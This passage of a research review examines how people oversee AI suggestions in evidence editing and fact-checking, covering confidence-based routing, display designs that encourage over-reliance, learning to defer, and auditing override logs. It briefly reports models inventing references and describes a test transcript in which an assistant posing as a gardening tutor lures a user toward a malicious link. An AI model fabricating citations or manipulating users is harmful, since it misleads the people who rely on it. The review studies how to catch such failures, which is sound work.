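The researchers did not measure what any editor did with the flags, so the pilot shows only that such a tool is feasible. They set the flagging cut-off using the same manuscript they reported results for, which probably makes those results look better than they would on other manuscripts. The tool also had no abstract for 43 of the references. Even perfect flags would show only that a source is relevant, not that it supports the claim.

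### Answering questions about the climate

In *CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025), people used an AI-assisted editor to write referenced answers to real questions about climate change. The 40 experts were mostly doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Another 17 people came from a community that runs public workshops on climate science.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, drafted an outline, which a person revised. The model turned the revised outline into a full answer, and the person revised that too. For each question, the model also wrote one answer without human help and another that merged all the existing answers.

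The curated answers averaged 4.8 references, and those the model wrote alone averaged 9.2. Huebscher and colleagues conclude that the experts cut the model's references substantially. But the study compared separate answers rather than the same answers before and after editing, so the drafts the experts received may have started with fewer references. The study doesn't report any check of whether the references the experts left out were sound.

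People then compared answers in pairs, never judging their own. A curated answer came first for 70.3% of the questions. But each question had at least three curated answers, one from the model alone and one merged answer, so a curated one would have come first at least 60% of the time by chance if all the answers had been equally good.

Average ratings allow a fairer comparison. They use the Elo system from chess, in which an answer scores higher if it wins more of its comparisons.

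| Type of answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Curated by people from the workshop community | 1044 ± 23 |
| Written by the model alone | 1033 ± 16 |
| Merged by the model | 1011 ± 16 |
| Curated by experts | 1007 ± 12 |

The 26-point gap between the model alone and the experts means the model's answer would win about 54% of the time. Expert curation did not improve the average answer and may have made it slightly worse. The workshop community did better than the experts. Its members searched more for evidence and added more of it by hand, but they produced only 8% of the curated answers and may simply have been more motivated.

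These ratings cover whole answers, so they don't show whether having fewer references helped or hurt. In a later comparison, experts rated the citations in curated answers well below those of Claude Opus 4.1, then a leading model. But Huebscher and colleagues also found that leading models without search invented between 10% and 25% of their references, so a long reference list can contain both more support and more invented references.

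### Suggested links on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's "add a link" feature works on a much larger scale. Software suggests words in an article that could link to other articles, and an editor accepts or rejects each suggestion. Other editors can later undo an accepted link, which gives a rough indication of whether the community agrees with the decision.

As with deleted sources, though, readers don't see the good links that editors reject. A low rate of reverted links would therefore be evidence that editors rarely accept bad suggestions, but it wouldn't show whether they accept the good ones.

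### When the human reference judgement is wrong

An editor can lose marks for a correct decision if the reference judgement is mistaken. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) looked at datasets that test whether AI models can detect unsupported content. In about 9% of cases, a GPT model and a Gemini model agreed with each other but not with the human label.

Two people then re-examined 141 cases in which at least one model disagreed with the label. After they corrected the labels, agreement among the labels and both models was almost as high as agreement between the models alone. This implies that most of the labels that both models disputed had been wrong. When only GPT disagreed with the label, the reviewers agreed with it in 8% of the cases from one dataset and 30% from the other. A label was therefore worth rechecking when both models disagreed with it, though a model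 that disagreed alone was usually wrong.

The adjudicators agreed on only 88% of the cases from one dataset and 83% from the other. Some decisions are so close that a second opinion will not settle them, and small differences between editors' scores on these cases mean little.

Experts also overlook faults in the evidence itself. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human evaluator found four errors in how research papers on microbes and cancer presented their results. GPT-5 found only one of them, a miscalculated percentage, but it also found three errors that the evaluator had missed. None of the models noticed the two faulty Venn diagrams or the wrong table label that the evaluator had found. Two other models reported errors that they had invented or distorted. Scoring GPT-5 only against the evaluator's list would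 have counted its three correct discoveries as false alarms.

### How often did experts reject sound evidence?

Only the two screening studies in the next table provide a direct count of sound items that people rejected.

| Study | What people mainly did | Who judged the result | Sound AI-selected items that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivekanantha and colleagues | Screened papers alongside GPT-5 | A senior author | 1 |
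| *Literature horizon scan for new scientific data on plants, microorganisms and animals* | Removed records that the AI had selected | An additional reviewer | 4 |
| Bouzinier and Etin | Changed labels and added missing items | One of the authors | None, because the reviewer rejected nothing |
| Mahesh and colleagues | Labelled references to test the tool | The same labels | Not measured |
| Huebscher and colleagues | Revised drafts and added evidence | People who compared the answers | Not measured |

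Even those two counts don't show how people respond when they see the AI's suggestion first, because the people in both studies screened the papers themselves and the researchers then compared their decisions with the AI's. None of the five studies gave experts a list of AI-suggested sources, recorded which ones they deleted, and had independent judges check the deleted sources.

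## How should suggestions be shown and shared out so that reviewers catch errors?

Reviewers tend to catch more errors when they see the evidence an AI found but not its verdict, and when they spend their time on the cases where the AI is least reliable. Both approaches worked in a fact-checking study at Google DeepMind. But they help only if the AI's confidence reliably indicates its accuracy and reviewers do better than the AI when that confidence is low.

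### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

Confidence-based routing accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to people to decide. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* on 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence's accuracy, and their majority verdict was the reference judgement.

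The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, that the researchers had trained to check facts. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they meant for each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, threw out badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining answers with that verdict. If the verdict was "accurate" in 20 of 33 usable answers, the confidence was 0.61.

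The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters, whom the researchers recruited online and who could search the web, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among them was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority vote 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%:

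Gain = (280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3% − 60.5%) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the sentences and were only 11 points better than the AI on those. The measured gain may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure it. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the exact threshold mattered little.

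### Ten ways of showing the AI's work

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters, some of whom had taken part in the first round, into ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different selection from the AI's output:

- Search results: the AI's queries, with links and short extracts.
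- Evidence: the quotations the AI had selected, always shown with the search results. Software checked that they were word for word.
- Reasoning: the separate claims and the AI's explanation of how the evidence bore on each.
- Verdicts: the AI's judgement of the whole sentence and, where the reasoning appeared, of each claim.
- Confidence: a label and a percentage, such as "low (65%)".

A debate display showed two full outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences if the paper reports it. "No clear change" means that any difference from the unaided group could be due to chance.

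| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Evidence | Better (79.3%) | No clear change (64.0%) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
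| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Overall verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the evidence display clearly raised average accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. Showing a verdict with reasoning or confidence made raters more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When raters saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts together, average accuracy was 69.8%, because the harm from accepting wrong answers cancelled most of the benefit from accepting right ones. That average implies that raters were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong.

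Quotations can still be useful when the AI's verdict is wrong, because the AI may find the right page but misread it, and a rater who sees only the quotation can read it correctly. The debate display gave raters the same kind of material but twice as much text as any other display, and they may have ignored it. The AI also had no training in arguing both sides.

Neither warnings nor a pay incentive solved the problem. Every display warned raters that the information could be misleading. In a further test, the researchers offered to double raters' hourly pay if they reached 80% accuracy, but when the AI was wrong, those who saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts still did worse than unaided raters.

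The best display depends on which cases people see. If the accuracy figures for these 280 sentences also held for easier ones, showing the AI's reasoning and verdict with the evidence would beat showing evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But by then the AI would do about as well without people. Routing therefore works well with evidence-only display, because people get the cases where the AI's verdict is least trustworthy and don't see that verdict.

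### The cost of better ratings, and the effect of practice

The researchers collected more ratings with the evidence display so they could use majority voting. The majority vote was now right about 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

Raters in the first, unaided round judged 25.2 sentences an hour, and those with evidence judged 14.8, though their sentences were also harder. At the slower rate, giving 280 sentences about five and a half ratings each would take roughly 100 hours. People corrected a net 67 of the AI's verdicts, so each net correction took about an hour and a half of rating.

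Some of the rise to 91.3% may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, when raters had more experience, unaided individuals judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly, up from 67.3%. Showing evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the display that showed everything lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Routing still helped, raising accuracy to 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with the evidence display.

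Even at 91.3% accuracy, about 168 of the 1,918 verdicts were wrong. About 125 of those were on sentences where the AI was confident and no rater made the decision. Better displays can't help with those errors, so anyone who uses routing should also have people check a random sample of the confident answers.

### Why routing added so little in other tasks

Jain also led a second study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which tested routing on a much wider range of tasks. Its 1,886 questions came from nine sources. Some required specialist science or long reading, some were puzzles, and others asked whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. The study's AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model.

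The researchers excluded one set of questions from the routing test because the AI got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the remaining questions to choose thresholds and the other 952 to measure the results. Routing raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a gain of four questions. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the gain may be due to chance.

| | DeepMind fact-checking | Several kinds of task |
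|---|---|---|
| AI, all cases | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| People's majority vote, all cases | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI, low-confidence cases | 60.5% | 37.7% |
| People's majority vote, low-confidence cases | 71.3% | 35.2% |
| Gain from routing | 1.6 points | 0.4 points |

Most of the difference comes from the low-confidence rows. In the DeepMind study, people were clearly better than the AI when it was unsure. In the wider study they were no better, because many questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people without specialist training. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing could have raised accuracy by about nine percentage points over the AI alone.

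The AI's confidence did not identify those questions. For the transcripts of possibly deceptive assistants, the AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. Researchers can rescale confidence that is too high across the board, but rescaling can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the AI is equally confident in both.

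The two studies' results are closer on similar tasks. Three of the four extra correct answers came from a set of 180 questions that required searching for facts. Routing gained 1.6 points on that set, the same as in the DeepMind study, although three questions are very weak evidence. The wider study also let its "unaided" participants use AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, which may have made their mistakes more like the AI's.

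Routing by type of problem might work better than by confidence. In one set of transcripts, people noticed when an assistant was manipulating someone into giving away information, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading the results afterwards and haven't tested a system that routes this way.

They also tried two kinds of help with the questions the AI was least sure about. One showed people the AI's two most likely answers with brief explanations. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly on questions where the AI's own answer was right. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those questions and by 5.3 points where the AI was wrong, and the smaller rise could be chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

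The other method split each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with some searches but failed completely on deception. In one transcript, an assistant posing as a gardening tutor tried to get someone to click a malicious link. The AI split the case into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and cats, and none were about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An editing tool could make a similar mistake by checking every fact in a source but not whether the source supports the claim.

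### Will people read the evidence?

Evidence can help only if people look at it. In a January 2026 experiment, *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues gave 208 people eight claims each from professional fact-checking sites. An AI labelled each claim true or false, with a level of certainty. Participants could open two evidence documents on the same screen, then either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

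Participants used correct verdicts 73.4% of the time (their retention rate) and wrong ones 35.7% of the time. If asking for more research counts as an override, their catch rate was therefore 64.3%. That is much better than treating correct and wrong verdicts alike, but the experiment can't show how much the evidence contributed, because every group had access to it.

The explanation varied by group. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read why it was certain or uncertain, and the third saw only the verdict and the certainty score. The type of explanation made no clear difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but having one reduced how much they read. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all the evidence documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups.

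An explanation can save reading time, but it may also lead reviewers to skip the reading that would reveal a mistake. It did no measurable harm here, perhaps because the explanations quoted the evidence and people could compare the two. Longer documents would make that comparison harder.

Putting the evidence on the same screen probably helped too. Nearly two-thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, while only 10–28% of people clicked links to outside sources in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues. The researchers hid where the evidence came from, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. An editor should see the publisher and date beside the quotation, because statistics alone are a poor guide to reliability.

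### Warning cues

A display can also use warnings to show people where to look. In the follow-up to the Pakistani trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, warning cues raised doctors' scores.

This may differ from the DeepMind result, where showing confidence beside a verdict led to over-reliance, because that confidence score came from repeated runs of the same AI, which may make the same mistake every time. A warning based on other models' answers might work better because their disagreement would add new information. But models often learn from similar data, so they can also share a mistake and give no warning.

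For an editor, a warning is a reason to open the source, not to delete it unread.

### Training a system to choose who decides

A confidence threshold takes no account of how good the reviewer is. Learning to defer trains a system to choose who should decide each case, using past cases where the AI's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer are all known. In a simple version, the system sends a case to a person if:

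P(person is right) − P(AI is right) > cost of asking ÷ cost of an error

Suppose an AI is 70% likely to be right about each of two citations, one in genetics and one in law. The editor, a geneticist, is 90% likely to judge the genetics citation correctly and 60% likely to judge the legal one correctly. A confidence threshold would treat both the same way, but a system that has learned the editor's strengths would send the editor only the genetics citation, provided that the burden of asking is less than a fifth of the harm from an error.

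*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compares such a system with a simple threshold on a set of small images. The researchers simulated three experts using labels from real people, adding errors until each expert was right about 44% of the time. They set the penalty for asking an expert at a twentieth of the penalty for a mistake. The learned rule balanced accuracy and the penalty for asking experts better than a rule that kept the AI's answer when its confidence was at least 50% and otherwise picked an expert at random. Part of its advantage came from choosing the right expert for each image, which a publisher with only one editor can't do.

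The method's training data must meet demanding conditions. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes, among other things, that researchers have the experts' answers to labelled examples and that the mix of cases stays the same after training. A change in the experts' behaviour would require a different model. At the DeepMind raters' pace of about four minutes per sentence, an editor would need more than 30 hours to work through 500 training examples, and somebody would still have to establish the correct answers.

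Editors' performance changes as they work. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises most existing methods for assuming that a person's performance stays constant. Its own system assumes that people improve at first and then tire, so it takes account of how much work they have already done. The DeepMind raters improved between rounds, so a rule trained on their early answers would have underestimated them later.

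### Judging before seeing the suggestion

Another way to limit over-reliance is to make people decide before they see the AI's suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an early experiment in which 199 people chose which ingredient to replace in pictured meals to cut carbohydrates. The researchers simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, including one that asked for their own answer before showing the AI's.

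When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the immediate display and 48% of the time with the designs that made them think first. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time with the immediate display and 27% with the other designs, compared with 49% for people without any AI, so thinking first prevented only part of the harm. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 56% and 57%, which implies that people who had to think first also used the AI's correct suggestions less.

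One reason may be that people defend an answer once they have given it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 cases in which 27 people first gave a different answer from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, even after the researchers allowed for who was right. An editor who has firmly rejected a source may therefore be slow to accept good evidence for it.

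A more recent trial with doctors found no overall benefit from making a judgment before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first and then revised scored 82%, up from 75% for their unaided answers. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

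This AI scored 87% by itself, so following it was usually a good idea. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order is better when the advice is often wrong. Doctors who answered first also took slightly longer, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631, though this difference could be due to chance. Without the six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the average was 723 seconds, and the difference of about a minute and a half was statistically significant.

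In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the AI, which tended to repeat them despite instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An editing system could easily avoid this by producing the suggestions before the editor starts, hiding them until the editor has made a first judgement, and never giving the AI that judgement.

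Extra steps can also annoy people. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, the designs that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Editors who must judge hundreds of sources twice may start entering their first judgement without thinking.

### Which designs suit an editor of evidence?

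For most sources, it is best to start by showing the editor the claim beside an exact quotation from the source, without a label such as "supported" or "95% confident". The quotation must be long enough to include any qualification, and the editor must be able to open the whole source. The tool should also show passages that count against the claim, because accurate quotations can mislead an editor if the AI selects only favourable ones.

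This advice goes somewhat beyond the DeepMind result. The raters in that study judged whether a sentence was true, with evidence to help them. An editor judges the evidence itself, and its presence in the draft already suggests the AI's verdict that it supports the claim. Hiding the verdict may therefore work less well in editing, and nobody has yet tested it on decisions to delete AI-suggested sources.

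Routing makes sense when editors have too many sources to check, but a publisher should first test whether its editors judge the sources the tool is unsure about more accurately than the tool does. If they don't, routing will waste their time or make the list worse. The test may not need to be large, since 280 sentences were enough to establish an 11-point difference in the DeepMind study. The publisher should test each kind of claim separately, because a tool whose confidence is reliable for simple facts may be no help in judging whether a study was well designed.

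The tool should send the editor a claim with all its sources, even if it flags only one of them as doubtful, because some sources support a claim only in combination.

Editors can read a source and record their own judgement before seeing the AI's suggestion. This is worth the extra time for a few important decisions, such as whether a guideline should rely on a particular trial. Doing this for a random sample of ordinary sources would also show how often the suggestions change editors' minds, without doubling the work on every source.

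Most of these experiments used lay people, and experts may be harder to mislead. In one condition of *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring, participants saw only the AI's label. When that label was wrong, experienced tutors gave a wrong answer 66.0% of the time and people recruited online 75.5% of the time. Since the tutors were still usually wrong in these cases, expertise is no reason to show editors the AI's verdict first. A publisher should repeat its tests as its editors gain experience, because a display that helps new editors may hinder experienced ones.

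## How can a record of overrides be audited?

To audit a record of overrides, an organisation should randomly sample both the suggestions its editors removed and those they kept. Other people should then judge the samples without knowing what the editors did. The record alone shows how often editors override the AI, but not how often they are right. The record has to include enough detail for someone else to judge each decision.

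### What to log

| What to record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The suggestion, the sentence it supports and a copy of the source passage | Web pages change, and editors rewrite sentences |
| The version of the model and its settings | An update may explain a change in the override rate |
| The AI's confidence, even if the editor never saw it | The auditor can compare items that looked alike to the AI |
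| The editor's first judgement, if the editor made one before seeing the suggestion | It separates mistakes the AI caused from mistakes the editor would have made anyway |
| The action: kept, removed, edited, moved or postponed | Moving a source to the right sentence is different from rejecting it |
| The reason | Some removals are for duplication, not error |
| The time taken, and whether the editor opened the source | Fast decisions may need a closer look |
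| The final text | The first action may not last |

The last row matters because a log of clicks can overcount or undercount overrides. In the Korean emergency department, the log listed 182 of the 382 sampled alerts as followed because the doctor had changed or deleted the order. But when Park and colleagues read the patients' records, they found that doctors had often entered the same prescription again. They counted any repeat within 48 hours as an override, which brought the total number of overrides to 355. Doctors had therefore overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts logged as followed.

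Allison McCoy and colleagues found the opposite problem with drug alerts for patients whose kidneys were suddenly failing. According to HealthExec's report on the *JAMIA* study, clinicians at first overrode 400 of 487 alerts (82%), but within 24 hours they had changed or stopped the drug in 228 cases (47%). Similarly, an editor may keep a source at first and cut the sentence that cites it later that day.

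A log needs more options than "accept" and "override". In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of blood-pressure alerts for people with kidney disease, doctors chose "remind me next visit" for 182 of 1,243 alerts. Counting those as acceptances or overrides would have been misleading.

The recorded reasons for overrides should be checkable. Alsaidan and colleagues studied two Saudi hospitals where the most common recorded reason, at 43.3% of overrides, was "physician approved override", which only repeats that the override happened. An editor's list could include "does not support the claim", "supports part of the claim", "retracted", "duplicate" and "better source available", with a box for comments.

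### Sampling both sides

Suppose an AI tool makes 10,000 suggestions, of which editors remove 3,000 and keep 7,000. An auditor draws 200 items at random from each group. Reviewers find that 50 of the 200 removed items were valid and 10 of the 200 kept items were invalid. Scaled up, that gives:

- Valid items lost = 3,000 × 50/200 = 750
- Invalid items kept = 7,000 × 10/200 = 350

The editors therefore kept about 6,650 valid items and removed about 2,250 invalid ones:

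- Retention rate = 6,650 ÷ (6,650 + 750) ≈ 90%
- Catch rate = 2,250 ÷ (2,250 + 350) ≈ 87%

Another sample would give slightly different numbers. The usual 95% interval for the number of valid items lost is:

3,000 × [0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 200)] ≈ 570 to 930

The same formula gives a range of about 140 to 560 for the number of invalid items kept. The retention rate is fairly precise, at roughly 88% to 92%, but the catch rate could be from about 79% to 94% because the estimate depends heavily on ten invalid items. An auditor who cares most about the catch rate should sample more of the kept items.

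The auditor needs to sample both removed and kept items. Checking only the removed items would still let the auditor estimate that editors had removed 750 valid items, but the catch rate could be anywhere from 24% (if every kept item were bad) to 100% (if none were). If the auditor checked only the kept items, the retention rate could be anywhere from 69% (if every removed item were valid) to 100% (if none were).

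The auditor must also scale up each group separately, because each removed item in the sample stands for 15 items and each kept item for 35. Adding the two samples together without these weights would incorrectly give a retention rate of 79% (190 of 240 valid items) and a catch rate of 94% (150 of 160 invalid ones).

Reviewers who know that a colleague deleted a source may look for faults in it, so they should see the removed and kept items in random order, with the original sentence and source restored. This is possible only if the log includes copies. When several sources together support a claim, reviewers need to see all of them.

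### Who should be the reference judge?

A small error rate among the reviewers can distort the results when invalid items are rare. Suppose the figures in the example are correct, but reviewers misjudge 5% of valid items and 5% of invalid ones. They would call 9.5% of the kept items invalid instead of 5%, and the auditor would estimate that 665 invalid items were kept instead of 350. The measured catch rate would fall from 87% to 77%, while the retention rate would hardly change.

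Error rates this high are realistic. In McCoy's study, reviewers agreed on whether the alert was appropriate in 85% of cases and on whether the clinician's response was appropriate in 78%. When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so disagreement on 22% of responses means at least 11% of the individual verdicts were wrong, before counting mistakes that both reviewers made. Discussion can correct some of these errors, although the junior reviewer may simply defer to the senior one.

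If the reviewers' error rate is known and is the same in both directions, the auditor can correct for it:

True share = (measured share − error rate) ÷ (1 − 2 × error rate)

In the example, (9.5% − 5%) ÷ 90% gives the true rate of 5%. The auditor can estimate the reviewers' error rate by giving them items whose status is already certain.

For a citation, the best judge is usually someone who knows the subject, has the whole source open and had no part in the original decision. A managing editor who told the staff to cut sources aggressively is a poor choice, because the audit partly tests that instruction. Reviewers should write down their criteria before seeing the sample and have a "can't decide" option. In six cases in the Korean study, reviewers could not decide whether the doctor's response was appropriate, partly because the system never prompted doctors for a reason.

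Some facts, such as a retraction notice or a laboratory result, are better evidence than a panel's opinion. Others emerge late, such as cancers that doctors diagnose years after a screening. Even then, auditors can use outcomes to test the panel's verdicts as a group, as rates of harm were used for the medication alerts that Poly and colleagues reviewed.

When qualified reviewers disagree for reasons of principle, as the two groups of doctors in Kano seem to have done over high blood pressure, the auditor should report the retention and catch rates under each standard, because a single verdict would hide the disagreement. If editors do well under one standard and badly under the other, the organisation has to choose a standard before it can say whether the editors need to change.

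### Suspicious patterns and their innocent explanations

An auditor can search the whole log for patterns that random samples might miss. Each pattern is a reason to investigate, but it can arise without anyone doing anything wrong.

| Pattern | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Two editors remove very different shares of similar items | One of them gets the harder topics | Assign items to both at random, then re-judge samples from each |
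| Removals cluster on one publisher or viewpoint | Those sources really are weaker, or the AI misreads that publisher's pages | Compare retention and catch rates for those sources with the rates for others |
| An editor decides within seconds | The item is obvious, or the editor read the source earlier | Re-judge fast and slow decisions separately |
| The removal rate changes after a model update | The suggestions have become better or worse | Re-judge samples from before and after, and stagger the next update |

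Removal rates alone can't show whether editors are biased. Suppose editors remove 40% of the sources that criticise a policy and 15% of those that support it. If many of the critical sources the AI proposed were invalid, the difference may reflect good editing. But if editors keep 92% of the valid supportive sources and only 70% of the valid critical ones, they are treating valid evidence differently depending on which side it supports. The auditor may need extra samples of both critical and supportive sources, since 200 removed items may include only a few on any one policy.

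Model updates are hard to interpret because people also change. Someone who sees a tool make early mistakes may distrust it for weeks, even after it improves. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 took account of such changes. They separate the effects of assistance as follows:

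- Immediate effect: results when people first use the tool, compared with never having it.
- Habituation effect: results after long use, compared with first use.
- Global effect: results after long use, compared with never having it, which equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
- Skilling effect: results when people lose the tool after long use, compared with never having it.

For instance, a tool might raise editors' accuracy by five percentage points in the first week, but editors might then grow careless and lose seven. Overall, accuracy would fall by two points, although a one-week trial would have shown a clear benefit.

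Wang and Baiocchi propose that different people start and stop using the tool at randomly chosen times, while some always have it and others never do. A publisher could introduce a model update the same way, giving the new version to randomly chosen editors in different weeks. Comparing editors within the same week would separate the update's effects from seasonal changes in the work. The design assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout a trial, so another update would mean starting again. The publisher can also log the new version's suggestions without showing them to editors who still use the old one, much as the Kenyan clinics ran their alerts silently.

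### Planted items and random assignment

Planted items are suggestions whose correct verdict the auditor already knows. If an auditor plants 100 bad sources and an editor removes 80, the editor's catch rate on them is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 72% to 88%. Planting good sources measures the retention rate in the same way. The auditor gets both results immediately, without waiting for a panel.

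Planted items have to resemble real ones. An invented paper with a dead link is much easier to catch than a real paper that supports a slightly weaker claim, so the best planted items are past suggestions that a panel has already judged. If editors catch 95% of the planted items but their estimated catch rate from the random sample is 80%, the planted items are probably too easy.

The auditor should also plant only a few suggestions at a time. If 1,000 suggestions normally include 50 bad ones, planting 50 more bad ones nearly doubles the share of bad suggestions, and people often search differently when their target is more common. The auditor should plant both good and bad suggestions and make sure that software deletes every bad planted one before publication. Editors should know that some suggestions are planted, but not which ones. If they find out about the planting only later, they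 may reasonably feel tricked.

Random assignment allows a fair comparison of editors. Suppose two editors each get 500 items at random from the same queue, and one removes 40% while the other removes 20%. The difference of 20 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 14 to 26, so differences between their items are very unlikely to explain it. Reviewers still have to judge samples from both editors to determine which one is right.

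The publisher should assign editors whole claims instead of single sources, since an editor who sees only one of two linked passages may wrongly delete it. It can also assign claims at random within each subject, so that geneticists don't edit legal citations. Giving a few claims to two editors shows how often they disagree about the same evidence.

### Do editors know anything the AI doesn't?

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether experts use information that an algorithm's data don't contain. In their notation, *X* is the data available to the algorithm, *Ŷ* is the expert's decision and *Y* is the true outcome. The test starts from the assumption that the expert adds nothing:

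*Y* is independent of *Ŷ*, given *X*

In other words, for cases that look identical in the data, the expert's decision is no guide to how they will turn out. The test checks this as follows:

1. Pair up cases that have the same data, or nearly the same.
2. Count the expert's mistakes across all the pairs.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two decisions. Then count the mistakes again.
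4. Repeat the previous step many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions do better than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

If the shuffled decisions almost never do better, the expert can probably tell apart cases that look the same to the algorithm.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital. A standard risk score helps with this decision by using nine facts, such as pulse and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as correct if the patient neither died nor was readmitted within that time.

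By this standard, doctors were right 55% of the time, while a rule that admitted everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time. But the rule would have sent home 27% of the patients who should have been admitted, and the doctors sent home only about 1%.

The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data. In 956 pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions didn't change the number of mistakes, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other home, and in two they had done the reverse. If the doctors had been guessing, the 44 pairs would have split about evenly, so they must have known something that the nine facts did not contain. For example, a patient might have told them about taking a blood thinner, which the score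 ignores.

An auditor can apply the same test to editors by pairing a removed source with a kept one to which the AI gave the same confidence, and using the reviewers' blind verdicts as the outcomes. Only about 4% of the pairs in the hospital study were informative, and a run with 100 pairs was inconclusive (*p* = 0.061). An audit may need fewer pairs because the editor's decision differs within every pair.

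A positive result would show that the editor adds information beyond the AI's confidence score, but not that the editor noticed something missing from the text the AI read. To test whether the editor did, the auditor would have to pair sources that match in everything the AI could read. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not extend easily to data with so many features.

A positive result also doesn't mean that editors should review everything. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, argue that an expert's information is worth having only if it changes the decision. Suppose the probability that a source is valid is 40% based on the AI's data, and the editor's reading raises it to 70%. A guideline that requires 95% certainty would leave the source out either way, and an exploratory search that requires only 20% would keep it either way.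 With a 50% threshold, the editor's reading would change the decision from removing the source to keeping it.

Shah and colleagues measure the value of the editor's reading as "boundary regret", the expected loss from sticking with the AI-only decision after learning what the expert knows. With a threshold of 50%, removing the source has a 70% chance of being a mistake and keeping it has a 30% chance, so the editor's reading prevents an average of 0.4 mistakes in this case and none in the other two.

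A test of the idea used an AI and five radiologists who read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of reader and condition. The radiologists' readings substantially improved the AI's probability estimates. But when a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a missed finding, the readings had no estimated value in 18 of the 25 combinations. Even among the tenth of cases where reader and AI disagreed most, the readings had no estimated value in an average of 97.4%.

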